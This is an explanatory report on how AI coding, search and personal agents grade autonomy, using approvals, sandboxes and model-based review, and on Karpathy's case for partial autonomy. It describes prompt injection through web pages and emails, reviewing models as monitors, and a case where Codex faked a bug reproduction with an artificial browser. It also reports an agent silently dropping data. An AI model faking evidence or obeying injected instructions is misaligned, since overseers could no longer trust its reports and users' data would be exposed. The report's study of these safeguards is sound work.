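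But a sandbox also doesn't check whether an action is harmful. A sandboxed agent can usually still delete the project folder, since it needs to write there to do its job. It can also ruin the courier's list. If the user approves running a command outside the sandbox, the command has whatever access her account has.

The two controls work best together. If the date job includes the migration that rewrites every past order, Codex's sandbox stops the agent from reaching the shop's live database over the network, so the agent has to request access. Somebody then needs to notice what the request is for. For its own staff, OpenAI requires Codex to stay inside a sandbox, turns on automated review, and restricts the network addresses Codex may contact, with approval needed for unfamiliar ones.

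### How automated review works for the user

In Claude Code, the reviewing model is Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Claude Code gives it the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups such as reading a file. Claude Code does not give it the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. The model is meant to block actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar systems or seem to follow hostile instructions the agent has come across.

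The long default block list includes changes to live databases, mass deletions in cloud storage, and merging a pull request that no human has approved. The model should stop the agent if it tries to run the migration of the shop's past orders on the live database. But the model allows ordinary pushes to the project's own repository, including its main branch, so a mistake in the date format could reach her colleagues without an approval prompt.

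The user can also set limits in conversation. If she writes "don't push", the reviewing model treats that as a reason to block pushes until she lifts the limit. Claude Code doesn't save her message as a rule, so the limit can disappear if it condenses the earlier conversation during a long session. Anthropic advises writing a deny rule when the limit has to hold.

Permission given in conversation is deliberately narrower. The user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "You can force-push" does not clear a block, because it doesn't identify the branch. Each permission normally covers one action. This is stricter than many people would be with a colleague, but it prevents a casual remark from authorising something quite different later.

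When the model blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. The user gets a notification and can approve a retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. When a job runs with no one present, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of the job.

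Cursor uses a small model to review the agent's calls, currently Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Anthropic's Haiku as a substitute. The reviewing model can read files on the user's machine before it decides, for example to see what a script would do. If it blocks a call, the agent may try something else. If the agent still judges the action appropriate, Cursor shows the user an approval prompt. Whether the user learns of a block therefore depends partly on the agent that was blocked, though the user still makes the final decision.

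Users can tell Cursor in plain English what they want to check themselves, such as every command that touches a particular cloud service. Cursor says these instructions make the reviewing model more likely to block those actions. They are easier to write than formal rules, but less certain to work.

Codex uses automated review only where it would otherwise have asked the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent keeps the same sandbox and limits, and only the reviewer changes. OpenAI says it uses a separate agent for review because the main agent is trying to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewing agent only has to decide whether the action should run.

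As of June 2026, the reviewing agent could approve low-risk and medium-risk actions but had to refuse critical ones. It could approve high-risk actions only with enough evidence that the user had authorised them. If the review failed or ran out of time, the action didn't run. Some requests still went to a person, including permission to control other apps on the computer, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

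### The change of defaults in 2026

On 22 May 2026, Cursor retired its "Ask Every Time" mode and stopped offering it to new users, although they can get the same behaviour from Allowlist mode with an empty list. On 29 May, Cursor made Auto-review the recommended default.

Anthropic followed on 14 August, when new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions began to use auto mode by default (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The company justified the change partly with an experiment in which automated review caught dangerous commands far more often than people did. Business customers on other plans initially had to opt in, so that their administrators had time to consider the change.

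Anthropic later made auto mode the starting mode on every plan for people using Claude Code in a terminal or in VS Code. On 22 October, it announced that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would follow the next week.

Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including those of organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law and those run by automated scripts with no mode set. People who had already set a different default keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch.

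OpenAI had not made the same change by September, when it still recommended that Codex users approve requests themselves. But Codex already ran edits and routine commands inside the project without approval, so the two products differed less than that recommendation suggests. Codex relied on the sandbox for much of what Claude Code had handled with approval prompts.

With the default settings in Claude Code or Cursor, a model is now usually the first check on a risky command. Users still choose the task, answer occasional prompts and can review the result, but they can no longer assume that they will be asked about each risky step by default.

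Cursor's cloud agents never ask the user to approve an action. Cursor's reason is that each agent works on its own machine, but that doesn't protect any outside services the programmer has connected. As of June 2026, OpenAI's cloud version of Codex first downloaded what the project needed, removed any passwords supplied for that stage, and then ran the agent without internet access unless the user had turned it on.

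### Researchers' designs and commercial products

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. They focused on permissions that individual users can set, because one rule for everybody often fits badly. For instance, a vendor might stop an agent from sending passport details to any website except a recognised airline's. That rule would be too strict for a customer of a small travel agency and too lax for someone who never wants an agent to share her passport.

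The 21 proposals pursued three main goals. Twelve tried to reduce the work of setting permissions, eleven defined their rules formally, and twelve enforced them predictably, without leaving the decision to a model. None achieved all three. Prudentia came close by combining formal rules with predictable enforcement, but it relied on asking the user to override its defaults with every query. Only six proposals clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later.

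To test the commercial agents, Michael and Roesner set up new accounts in May and June 2026 and gave each agent a few permissions, if it offered any. For example, they asked the chatbots to draft and send an email, and repeated the task under each setting. Then they withdrew the permissions and checked whether the agent had really lost them.

ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting and offered no way to approve one in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser and opened Gmail without asking. A vendor may build in checks, such as the one at checkout that Staufer and colleagues recorded, without letting the user choose what they cover.

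The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who had chosen that setting would reasonably have expected a prompt. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. Old sessions kept that access, and someone could reopen them later.

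Codex was more transparent, with a clearly labelled switch for automated review that was off by default. But the switch applied to the whole session, so a user could not have the model review package installations while she reviewed branch deletions herself.

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents often force people to choose between constant prompts and a reviewing model that they can barely control. This seems fair for the chatbots they tested, but it is less fair to coding tools such as Claude Code, which they mention only briefly. In Claude Code, a programmer can write one rule requiring approval for "git push", leave auto mode on for everything else, and still get a prompt before the agent deletes a remote branch. But she has to know that deleting a remote branch counts as a push, and she has to write the rule before she leaves the agent unattended.

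Software could save her that effort by learning rules from her past answers, and some of the proposals try to do this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Even a programmer who read every prompt carefully could approve ten ordinary pushes without meaning to approve a deletion.

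## How do search products grade autonomy, from quick answers to agents that act?

The programmer is allergic to her new cat and wants an air purifier for her 200-square-foot bedroom. She could ask a search product for a short recommendation, request a long report, or tell an agent to choose a purifier and order it. With the recommendation or the report, the main danger is that she believes a false claim, but the agent can also spend her money.

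### One question at four levels

Karpathy cited Perplexity, an AI search company, as one example of an autonomy slider because its users could choose between a quick search and longer research. For a quick answer, a product like this runs a few web searches, passes the results to a language model and returns a few paragraphs with links. Within seconds, the programmer might read that a certain purifier "covers 400 square feet", with a link to the manufacturer's website.

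A longer search repeats the cycle and uses the first results to decide what to look up next. OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT* (2026) recommends Chat for quick answers and a separate setting called Work for larger tasks with "a clear, reviewable output". The programmer could ask Work for a spreadsheet that compares five purifiers by price, noise and the cost of new filters. Longer tasks may take more time and credits, so OpenAI advises starting in Chat if a conversation is enough.

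*Deep research* modes plan an investigation, carry it out and write a report with citations. When Google launched its version in Gemini in December 2024, it showed users a research plan they could change before work began. OpenAI's version followed in February 2025, took 5 to 30 minutes and listed its steps and sources in a side panel. Perplexity launched one the same month and said it read hundreds of sources and finished most tasks in under three minutes. Newer models have replaced these versions, so the launch figures in the table are only a rough guide.

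| Level | Time | What it reads | What she sees meanwhile | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | Seconds | A few web pages | Very little | A few paragraphs with links |
| Longer search or task | Usually minutes | More pages, over several rounds | Signs of progress | A fuller answer, or a file such as a spreadsheet |
| Deep research | About 3 to 30 minutes at launch | Up to hundreds of sources | A plan or a list of steps | A long report with citations |
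| Agent | Minutes, or days if the job is ongoing | Whatever the job needs, including her accounts | A browser view or activity log, and requests for approval | An order, a booking or a sent message |

Like a coding tool's Plan mode, Google's plan lets the user make corrections before the work starts. If the programmer notices that the plan doesn't mention noise, she can add it before Gemini spends several minutes comparing machines that are too loud to have near her bed.

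A user can't tell from the level of autonomy how much of her private information the product can reach. Both Chat and Work can use plugins, which connect ChatGPT to apps such as Gmail. If she has installed the Gmail plugin, a ten-second question in Chat could draw on her email, while a half-hour research report might use only public web pages.

Agents have changed faster than the reading modes. OpenAI has marked its July 2025 launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, as outdated. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help collection covered that agent, a newer cloud browser, a payment service and personal agents called Dots. It also had a page on the retirement of Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Google took a narrower approach to shopping in November 2025. American users could set a target price for a product, and when the price fell far enough, Google offered to buy it from participating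 shops after the users confirmed the details.

### Checking what the product claims

Suppose the programmer opens the link behind "covers 400 square feet" and finds that the figure is for a larger purifier. The check takes her half a minute and saves her from buying one too weak for the room. If she doesn't open the link, no approval prompt will catch the error, because the product hasn't attempted any action.

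Venkit, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested how often such links support the claims they are attached to. They split each answer into separate statements and scored how confident the answer sounded. They then built one grid of the sources each statement cited and another of the sources that supported it. Comparing the grids shows which citations lead to pages that don't back the claim, and which statements none of the listed sources support.

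Citation accuracy, the share of citations that support their statements, ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. For both the quick answer engines and the deep research agents, a large fraction of statements also had no support in any of the sources those systems listed. Those statements could still be true, since a model can correctly state facts that its sources leave out, but readers couldn't confirm them from the links provided.

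The audit also found that answers to questions on which people disagree were often one-sided and highly confident. Deep research modes were less overconfident but still very one-sided. If the programmer asks why air purifiers help people with cat allergies, a product could cite five real studies that found a benefit and omit the ones that found none. She could open every citation, find each one accurate and still be misled. Asking for the evidence against purifiers would be a better check.

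In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study of quick answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. News is hard for these products because the facts change daily, so the rate for questions about air purifiers could well be lower. Both audits tested 2025 models, so current products may do better.

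### Are longer reports harder to check?

Suppose a quick answer has five citations, a deep research report has sixty, and 80% of the citations in each are accurate. The programmer should expect one bad citation in the answer and twelve in the report. At a minute per link, checking every citation would take her five minutes for the answer and an hour for the report.

She might check only a sample of the report's citations. If she opens five of the sixty at random, there is about a 31% chance that all five are sound and she wrongly concludes that the rest are too. If she finds a bad one, there are probably eleven more.

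These numbers are only an illustration. Venkit and colleagues audited the products but did not time readers, and a report's accuracy may differ from a quick answer's. They found that deep research modes can score well on citation thoroughness, which measures how many of the available supporting sources an answer cites. Thorough citation makes it easier to find support for a claim, but it also gives readers more links to open.

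The programmer doesn't need to check all sixty, though, because her purchase depends on perhaps three facts: what size of room the purifier can handle, how loud it is at night and whether its filter traps cat allergens. She can check those about as quickly in a report as in a short answer if each has its own link.

Conclusions that combine many sources are harder to check. "The best value for allergy sufferers" might rest on prices from one site, noise tests from another and filter costs from a third. A shopper couldn't confirm it on any single page and would have to redo part of the comparison. A long report is harder to verify as a whole, but not always harder to use safely for one decision. Someone who relies on all of it, such as an employee who forwards the report to her manager as her own work, has to verify the whole report.

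### Confirming an action or taking over

Checking the sources is no longer enough once a product can buy things or send messages. In its *Operator System Card*, OpenAI warned that its first browsing agent could make mistakes that are "challenging to reverse". The company added confirmation prompts before critical actions.

Browsing agents also use *takeover*, in which the user controls the agent's browser for a step and then hands it back. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the agent then tries to continue from where it stopped, although OpenAI says it may have to restart or ask again. OpenAI also says ChatGPT doesn't capture passwords or other sensitive data the user types during takeover.

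Takeover, where the programmer does a step herself, is a stronger protection than confirmation, where she can approve what the agent has prepared without reading it. If she has to type the amount of a bank transfer herself, she can still get it wrong, but she is less likely to overlook it.

It is also slower. Futurism quoted an early user of Operator who found it "simply too slow" and was also annoyed that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to. More interruptions wouldn't have satisfied this user unless they came at the right moments.

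OpenAI has since added a confirmation step for shopping. On 13 November 2026 it launched ChatGPT Wallet for American Pro subscribers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. Before paying, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The payment network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop has access to the real one.

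This protects the programmer well against a stolen card number or a surprise charge, but less well against the mistake about room size. That mistake happened earlier, when she or the agent trusted a bad citation, so the approval screen would show the purifier and price she expected. Her fingerprint would confirm that she approved the purchase, even if her reasons for it were wrong.

Websites can also limit an agent, whatever its user has allowed. According to Constantin, Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets. Fraud systems may cancel legitimate purchases as well.

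Other companies have slightly different rules for when an agent needs the user's approval. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, which works inside the user's browser, offers the option "Always allow actions on this site". Anthropic says that Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's xAI, relies more on automated review. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, most actions run on their own, and the user gets an approval card for the rest, sometimes with a warning such as "This can't be undone".

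A stop button is a poor substitute for any of these checks. Mistral, a French AI company, also sells an agent called Work. The company's *Safety and approvals* warns that pressing stop may not interrupt a running action. If the action has already reached the outside system, users should treat it as done.

### What Dots and Muse do unasked

Operator's takeover step depended on someone being nearby to take over, but the personal agents that OpenAI and Meta launched in 2026 keep working after the user has gone to bed.

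OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September for jobs such as scheduling meetings, arranging travel and budgeting (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Each dot has its own computer and can use the apps its owner connects. Between conversations, it can review those apps and run scheduled checks, but this unprompted research is read-only (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*).

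Meta's Muse also keeps working after the user closes the app and returns to the user when something changes or it needs approval, according to Relevant Audience's *Meta launches Muse, an AI agent that books, fills forms and buys*. It asks before sending an email or completing a purchase, but Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that it can do more "low-risk" tasks without permission.

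| | Dots, early December 2026 | Muse, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Does unasked | Read-only research in connected apps, scheduled checks | Tasks that count as low-risk, suggestions |
| Asks first | Payments, bookings, signing in with a saved password | Purchases, sending email |
| What the user can adjust | Website access, app permissions, her own rules | Access to each app, what it remembers |
| How she can follow the work | A list of current and past tasks, with their steps | A record of past and planned actions |

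Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's help pages, reports that OpenAI also requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money.

Since 2 December, a dot has been able to log in to supported websites with a saved password once the user approves, and it stays signed in until the session expires. If the programmer approves a login to an appliance shop on Monday, the dot may still be signed in to her account on Thursday. It should ask before paying for anything, but it already has access to whatever else the account contains. To sign it out, she has to clear the site's cookies in the cloud browser's settings.

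A user can make a dot ask before it opens each new website by choosing "Always ask". OpenAI doesn't recommend the opposite setting, "Always allow". For connected apps, OpenAI lists options that vary by account and app. ChatGPT may ask before it reads anything, read freely but ask before making changes, or approve low-risk actions by itself. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, in which users set their own preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Users can also pause their dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

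An employee may have fewer choices, because from 18 November OpenAI made Dots available to eligible organisations on its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans unless their administrators opted out.

Muse lets people limit its access to each app. For example, a user can let it read her email but not send any, PPC Land reports. Like a sandbox, this limit still applies if she approves something by mistake. But Muse can also set up its own connections to outside services that have a public API. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told Engadget that it "isn't really limited in what it can do". A user who restricts Muse's access to her email should also check what else it has connected to.

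With both products, a lot depends on what counts as "low-risk". Buying the purifier clearly needs approval. It is less obvious whether the agent should ask before giving a shop the programmer's home address for a delivery quote, or signing her up to a mailing list for a 10% discount. Both steps are free, but they disclose information she can't take back.

Reading can be risky too once an agent has access to private accounts. A web page or email can contain hidden instructions meant to trick the agent, an attack called *prompt injection*. A page of purifier reviews might tell a dot to recommend one brand, or to copy the user's recent emails into a form. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says its defences reduce this risk but "do not eliminate it". Grok Bot's automated review counts only the user's own messages as requests, so an instruction in an email shouldn't authorise anything.

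OpenAI expects people to eventually stop confirming each purchase. According to Constantin, they would let an agent do all their shopping within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods. A $300 limit would stop the agent from ordering a $900 purifier, but not a $150 one that is too small for the bedroom.

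## Why do developers offer levels instead of one general-purpose agent?

Most coding and search products offer several levels of autonomy instead of a single agent that accepts any request, decides how much to do and comes back when it has finished. Karpathy made the best-known argument for levels in June 2025. He was a founding member of OpenAI and had spent five years at Tesla working on its driver-assistance system, Autopilot.

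### Karpathy's argument for partial autonomy

In his talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy described the abilities of language models as uneven. They could recall more than any one person, but they also made mistakes that hardly any person would, such as treating 9.11 as greater than 9.9. They made up facts and could be manipulated by malicious instructions. A programmer can often guess which parts of a human colleague's work need a second look, but an agent may get the hard part right and then fail at something she would never think to check.

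People and models therefore had to share the work, with the model generating and the person verifying. Karpathy wanted them to alternate as quickly as possible to get more done. A model could produce a 1,000-line change almost instantly, but this helped him little because he still had to read it for bugs and security holes.

He concluded that developers should build interfaces that make checking faster, because reading plain text takes effort, whereas a red and green diff shows at a glance what has changed. He also argued that people should keep the AI "on the leash" with small changes and precise requests, because a vague request often produces something that fails the check and requires another round.

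He had the same idea for teaching. One app would help a teacher create a course, and a second would teach it to students. The teacher could inspect the course before students used it, and the AI would have a syllabus to follow.

An autonomy slider lets users choose how much the AI does on its own, depending on how complex the task is. Karpathy told developers to build products this way and then increase the autonomy over time.

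His argument is mostly about getting useful work done. He mentioned security, but his main complaint about an overeager agent was that it left him with too much to check. If checking took little effort, or if software could do it for him, he would have much less reason to keep changes small. Someone who mainly worries about harm to other people might still want small changes.

### A perfect drive in 2013

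Karpathy's caution came partly from seeing how slowly self-driving cars developed. In 2013, a friend who worked at Waymo took him for a half-hour ride in a self-driving car through Palo Alto, on highways and city streets. Nobody had to intervene, and he concluded that self-driving cars were imminent. Twelve years later, companies were still working on the technology, and people in remote centres still helped cars that looked driverless.

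One good drive was weak evidence that the car was safe. A car that made a dangerous mistake once every ten hours, on average, would still complete about 95% of half-hour rides without one. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) quotes Karpathy as saying "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()", meaning that a demonstration has to work in only one case, while a product has to work in all of them.

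In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told Patel in the podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that reliability improves through a "march of nines", in which each extra nine takes about as much work as the last. Getting from 99% to 99.9%, for example, takes about as much work as getting from 90% to 99%. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years.

Patel objected that much of that time had gone into teaching cars to perceive the world, whereas language models already come with general knowledge. Giving an agent a new job might be more like moving a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because the models still had many gaps. He also thought a mistake in serious software could be as bad as a crash or worse, for example if it leaked millions of people's Social Security numbers.

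The comparison is weaker for everyday programming, where people can often undo a mistake, as nobody can with a crash.

Karpathy summed up his advice as "less Iron Man robots and more Iron Man suits". In the films, Tony Stark's powered suit makes him stronger and can sometimes fly without him, so it also has something like an autonomy slider. Karpathy preferred suits "at this stage", while models were still fallible, and expected the slider to move toward more autonomy over roughly the next decade.

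### When are small steps worth the extra checks?

A hypothetical example shows when small steps help. Suppose the programmer asks an agent to move her shop to a new payment company, which takes 100 steps. Each step has a 99% chance of being right, regardless of the others, and one wrong step spoils the result. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

If she checks only at the end, and the agent starts over whenever something is wrong, it will need about 2.7 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.366). If she checks every ten steps, each block of ten has about a 90% chance of being right, and the agent repeats only the blocks that fail. The table gives the averages for both methods, for this agent and for one that gets 99.9% of its steps right.

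| Reliability of each step | When she checks | Steps the agent takes | Checks she makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Once, at the end | 273 | 2.7 |
| 99% | Every ten steps | 111 | 11 |
| 99.9% | Once, at the end | 111 | 1.1 |
| 99.9% | Every ten steps | 101 | 10 |

With the 99% agent, about eight extra checks save roughly 160 steps, or about 20 per check. With the 99.9% agent, nine extra checks save about ten steps, or roughly one per check. If a step takes ten seconds, an extra check is worth about three minutes of her time with the first agent and about ten seconds with the second. Both figures are generous because they value the agent's time as highly as hers.

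This assumes that every check takes the same amount of time. If the time depends on how much she has to read, small blocks are always faster, because she has less to reread after a mistake. With the better agent, though, they would only reduce her reading from 111 steps to 101, which is hardly worth ten interruptions.

Small steps also help much less if she isn't paying attention. Suppose she checks the 99% agent's work in ten blocks and misses half of the faulty ones. Only about 60% of her finished jobs will then be right, compared with 54% if she checks once at the end and misses half of the faulty results.

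Real mistakes are rarely independent. If the agent misunderstands the job at the start, it may repeat the same error in every block, and starting again won't fix it. Checking the plan carefully once could then save more work than ten later checks. Without checks, the better agent still fails the whole job about one time in ten, so a tenfold improvement in each step has only brought the task to what Karpathy calls the first nine, or 90% reliability.

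### Commercial reasons for offering levels

Levels also make business sense, although vendors seldom spell out their motives, especially on cost and liability.

One advantage of levels is that a new product can fit into work people already do. Karpathy praised Cursor for keeping a traditional editor, where a person could still do everything by hand, while adding AI that worked in bigger chunks. A programmer could install it without changing her habits and try the agent when she felt ready. Karpathy was speaking as a user, so this is evidence of why the design appealed to him, not of why the company chose it.

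Levels can also help vendors win customers' trust gradually. Early in 2025, executives at OpenAI and Salesforce called it "the year of agents". The Information later reported that truly autonomous agents had not arrived and that technology leaders were telling companies to lower their expectations. A vendor with several levels had something useful to sell in the meantime. Customers could start with small jobs and hand over larger ones if those went well. Vendors probably saw this advantage, but that is an inference.

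Cost probably matters too. Completing a line may take one short request to a small model, while an agent can make hundreds of requests to a large one. A vendor that charges a fixed monthly fee therefore has a reason to discourage customers from using an agent for small fixes, though charging by use creates the opposite incentive. In *State of Play*, a talk on coding assistants, Böckeler (2026) says leaders have to weigh the cost of autonomy, along with security risks and maintainability, against speed.

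There is less evidence that developers offer levels to limit their liability. Feng and colleagues recommend their lowest level for high-stakes expert work, partly because leaving the user out can cause "accountability concerns and legal consequences", but this is researchers' advice and doesn't show why vendors offer levels. A company might well want to be able to show that the user approved an action that later went wrong. In the October interview, Karpathy asked how agents would work legally and how anyone would insure them, but he didn't offer an answer.

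Finally, customers differ in how much of the work they want to do themselves. Feng and colleagues note that people learning a skill benefit from doing part of the work, even when an agent could do it all. But an accountant who needs a quick script may not want to learn programming.

One person can also want several levels within the same project. When Karpathy wrote nanochat, an 8,000-line program for building a small chatbot, he relied mostly on autocomplete, which he called "my sweet spot" when he spoke to Patel. He found it quicker to go to the right place in the code and type a few letters than to explain in English what he wanted. Agents also kept trying to replace his unusual code for coordinating several processors with the standard method. But he let AI do more when he rewrote one component in Rust, a programming language he knew less well, because he had a working version in another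 language and tests to compare the two. This may be the strongest commercial reason to offer levels, since he would not have used an agent-only product for most of the project.

### How Karpathy came to hand over his coding

In that October interview, Karpathy said agents "just don't work", at least as substitutes for an employee. The Decoder reported that in November he still did about 80% of his coding manually and left 20% to agents, but that by December the proportions had reversed. Willison (2026) quotes him saying in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

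In March 2026, he said on the podcast No Priors that he had probably not typed a line of code since December, which Fortune (2026) also reported. He now gave several agents a feature each and reviewed their work as well as he could, depending on how much he cared about the code. He advised people to remove themselves as the bottleneck, whereas in June 2025 he had wanted to help them check the work faster.

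Karpathy's main example was AutoResearch, an experiment in which an agent tried to improve the training of a small language model. He gave the agent an objective, a way to measure success and limits on what it could change, then left it running overnight. He had already tuned the model himself, drawing on two decades of experience, but the agent found settings he had missed.

He said on No Priors that the method suits only tasks with results that software can measure, because "if you can't evaluate, then you can't auto-research it". Agents still reminded him of both a brilliant PhD student and a ten-year-old. One agent ran his lights, heating and security camera, but he hadn't let it into his email or calendar because he was "still a little bit suspicious". He had given agents larger tasks and stopped approving their steps, but he still limited what they could access.

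In his April *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy compared agents to interns who fill in the details while the human takes charge of the specification, design and oversight. His example was a payment bug in MenuGen, his app for illustrating restaurant menus. Customers signed in with a Google account and paid through Stripe. The agent matched payments to accounts by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for the two services could pay and receive nothing.

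Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), so his later accounts of its products are those of an employee. Before joining, he had already made the big change in how he works, and had said on No Priors that people inside AI companies can't speak completely independently.

That November, Karpathy used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to build an interactive map of the United States from the data of 31 federal agencies. *Coding agents compress messy ETL into a single shift* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the work took seven hours and about 45,000 lines of code. That was 45 times the size of the change he had said in 2025 was no use to him. Karpathy noted that the agent had dropped a few states and territories without saying so. A wrong figure for one county is harder to spot on a map than a missing state, and O'Shei points out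 that checking every county against the original data remains difficult.

### The case for letting agents finish the job

In *The third era of AI software development* (February 2026), Cursor's Truell draws a broader conclusion from the same improvement in models, dividing AI programming into three periods. Programmers first used autocomplete. They then directed agents through a conversation, and Cursor's agent users came to outnumber its autocomplete users. In the third period, cloud agents work alone for hours and people review recordings instead of diffs.

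Truell argues that a person can steer only a few agents at once if each needs attention at every step. When agents work alone, he says, the same person can run many of them and spend their time defining problems and deciding how to judge the results. He reported that such agents created 35% of the pull requests Cursor merged internally, and he predicted that within a year they would do the vast majority of development work.

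The 35% figure shows that Cursor trusted these agents with a lot of its own work, but it doesn't measure how many of the changes later caused problems or how long people spent reviewing them. Cursor also had a product to promote, since it had launched its new cloud agents the day before. Still, other developers described similar changes. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, Osmani quotes the creator of Claude Code as saying that the tool wrote "pretty much 100%" of his team's code. Osmani adds that the shift may apply more to new or personal projects than to older software.

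Automated tests are probably the best answer to Karpathy's original worry. A test that runs in a second makes frequent checks worthwhile even for the 99.9% agent, without interrupting anyone. Tests therefore strengthen the case for working in small steps while reducing the need to ask a person at each one.

In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Luu says that heavy testing with no human review produced much better software than any review-based workflow he had seen or heard of. He admits he is biased, because he spent the first decade of his career at a company with unusually thorough testing. This is one engineer's experience, but it weakens the assumption that a person must read code for it to be good.

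Luu also describes a case in which an agent faked its evidence. In mid-2025 he asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. It named one and produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing afterwards. When he tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result. The models have improved since then, but a reviewer who relies on recordings instead of diffs still needs to know that the recordings show the real program.

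Tests can also miss a flawed design. In the MenuGen case, a test customer with the same email address for both accounts would have received her credits, and the test would have passed. To write a test that exposed the flaw, somebody first had to realise that real customers might use two addresses.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people increase as users give up more control to an agent, and that nobody should build the most autonomous kind. Systems in which the model writes and runs new code are at the top of their scale. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) makes a related argument about AI that can develop its own objectives, without responsible human oversight.

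Read strictly, the first definition would cover many products now on sale, because coding agents already routinely write and run new code. Few would meet the second definition, because a person normally still sets the goal.

Feng and colleagues cite Mitchell and colleagues' argument and share their concern that responsibility becomes harder to trace as AI acts more independently. But Feng's group would let developers set a high level for a suitable task, which seems the better rule for an agent like AutoResearch. The agent wrote and ran code all night, but it had a fixed goal, clear limits and a score that people could check, and the worst likely outcome was some wasted computing time.

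That answer doesn't work as well for a general-purpose agent with access to someone's bank account, email and customer records. Such an agent has no simple score to aim for, and its mistakes can hurt people who never agreed to the experiment. Mitchell and colleagues are right that giving up more control adds risk, all else being equal. A good sandbox can offset some of that risk, but human approval does very little if the approver is distracted.

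### Which of Karpathy's premises still hold?

Models still fail in unexpected ways, though less often. The agent that reconciled data from 31 agencies also lost entire states from the data. In April 2026, Karpathy said that the best models could rework 100,000 lines of code, yet might tell someone who wants to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away because it is so close.

People no longer have to do all the verification, since tests can check much of the code and a second model can review risky actions. But human review is still the bottleneck for anything those methods can't judge, and agents now produce far more for people to check. Better interfaces for reviewing this work are therefore as useful as they were in 2025, provided the agent can't fake what they show.

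Keeping every change small is now poor advice for work that has good tests and is easy to undo, though it still makes sense where a mistake would be permanent or only a person would notice it.

Karpathy had expected the autonomy slider to move over a decade, but most of his own coding moved in a few weeks. His caution about email suggests that a level of autonomy that is right for code may be wrong for other parts of a person's life.

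A single agent could replace the slider if it reliably stopped to ask whenever it should. On No Priors, Karpathy named this as one of the things models still did badly, because it is hard to measure and therefore hard to train. Until models improve, someone else has to decide how far each job should run unattended. Osmani suggests asking what level a task should get and "what verification makes that level defensible". For the move to a new payment company, tests with dummy cards could justify letting the agent work alone for hours, but the programmer should check how it matches payments to customers before anyone pays with real money.

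## How much autonomy do people grant, and how closely do they watch?

With his slider, Karpathy assumes that people will choose a level for each task. By late 2026, researchers could compare that assumption with logs of real coding sessions, users' saved settings and developers' accounts of their own habits.

In March 2025, Cursor had about 2.5 users of Tab, its autocomplete, for every user of its agent. By early 2026 it had two agent users for every Tab user, and according to Truell, most Cursor users never touched the Tab key. These ratios count people, though, so someone who asks the agent for a two-line fix and reads every edit counts the same as someone who leaves it running unattended.

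### What Claude Code's logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so users had to turn on full auto-approval themselves. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

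More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins work on a message and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

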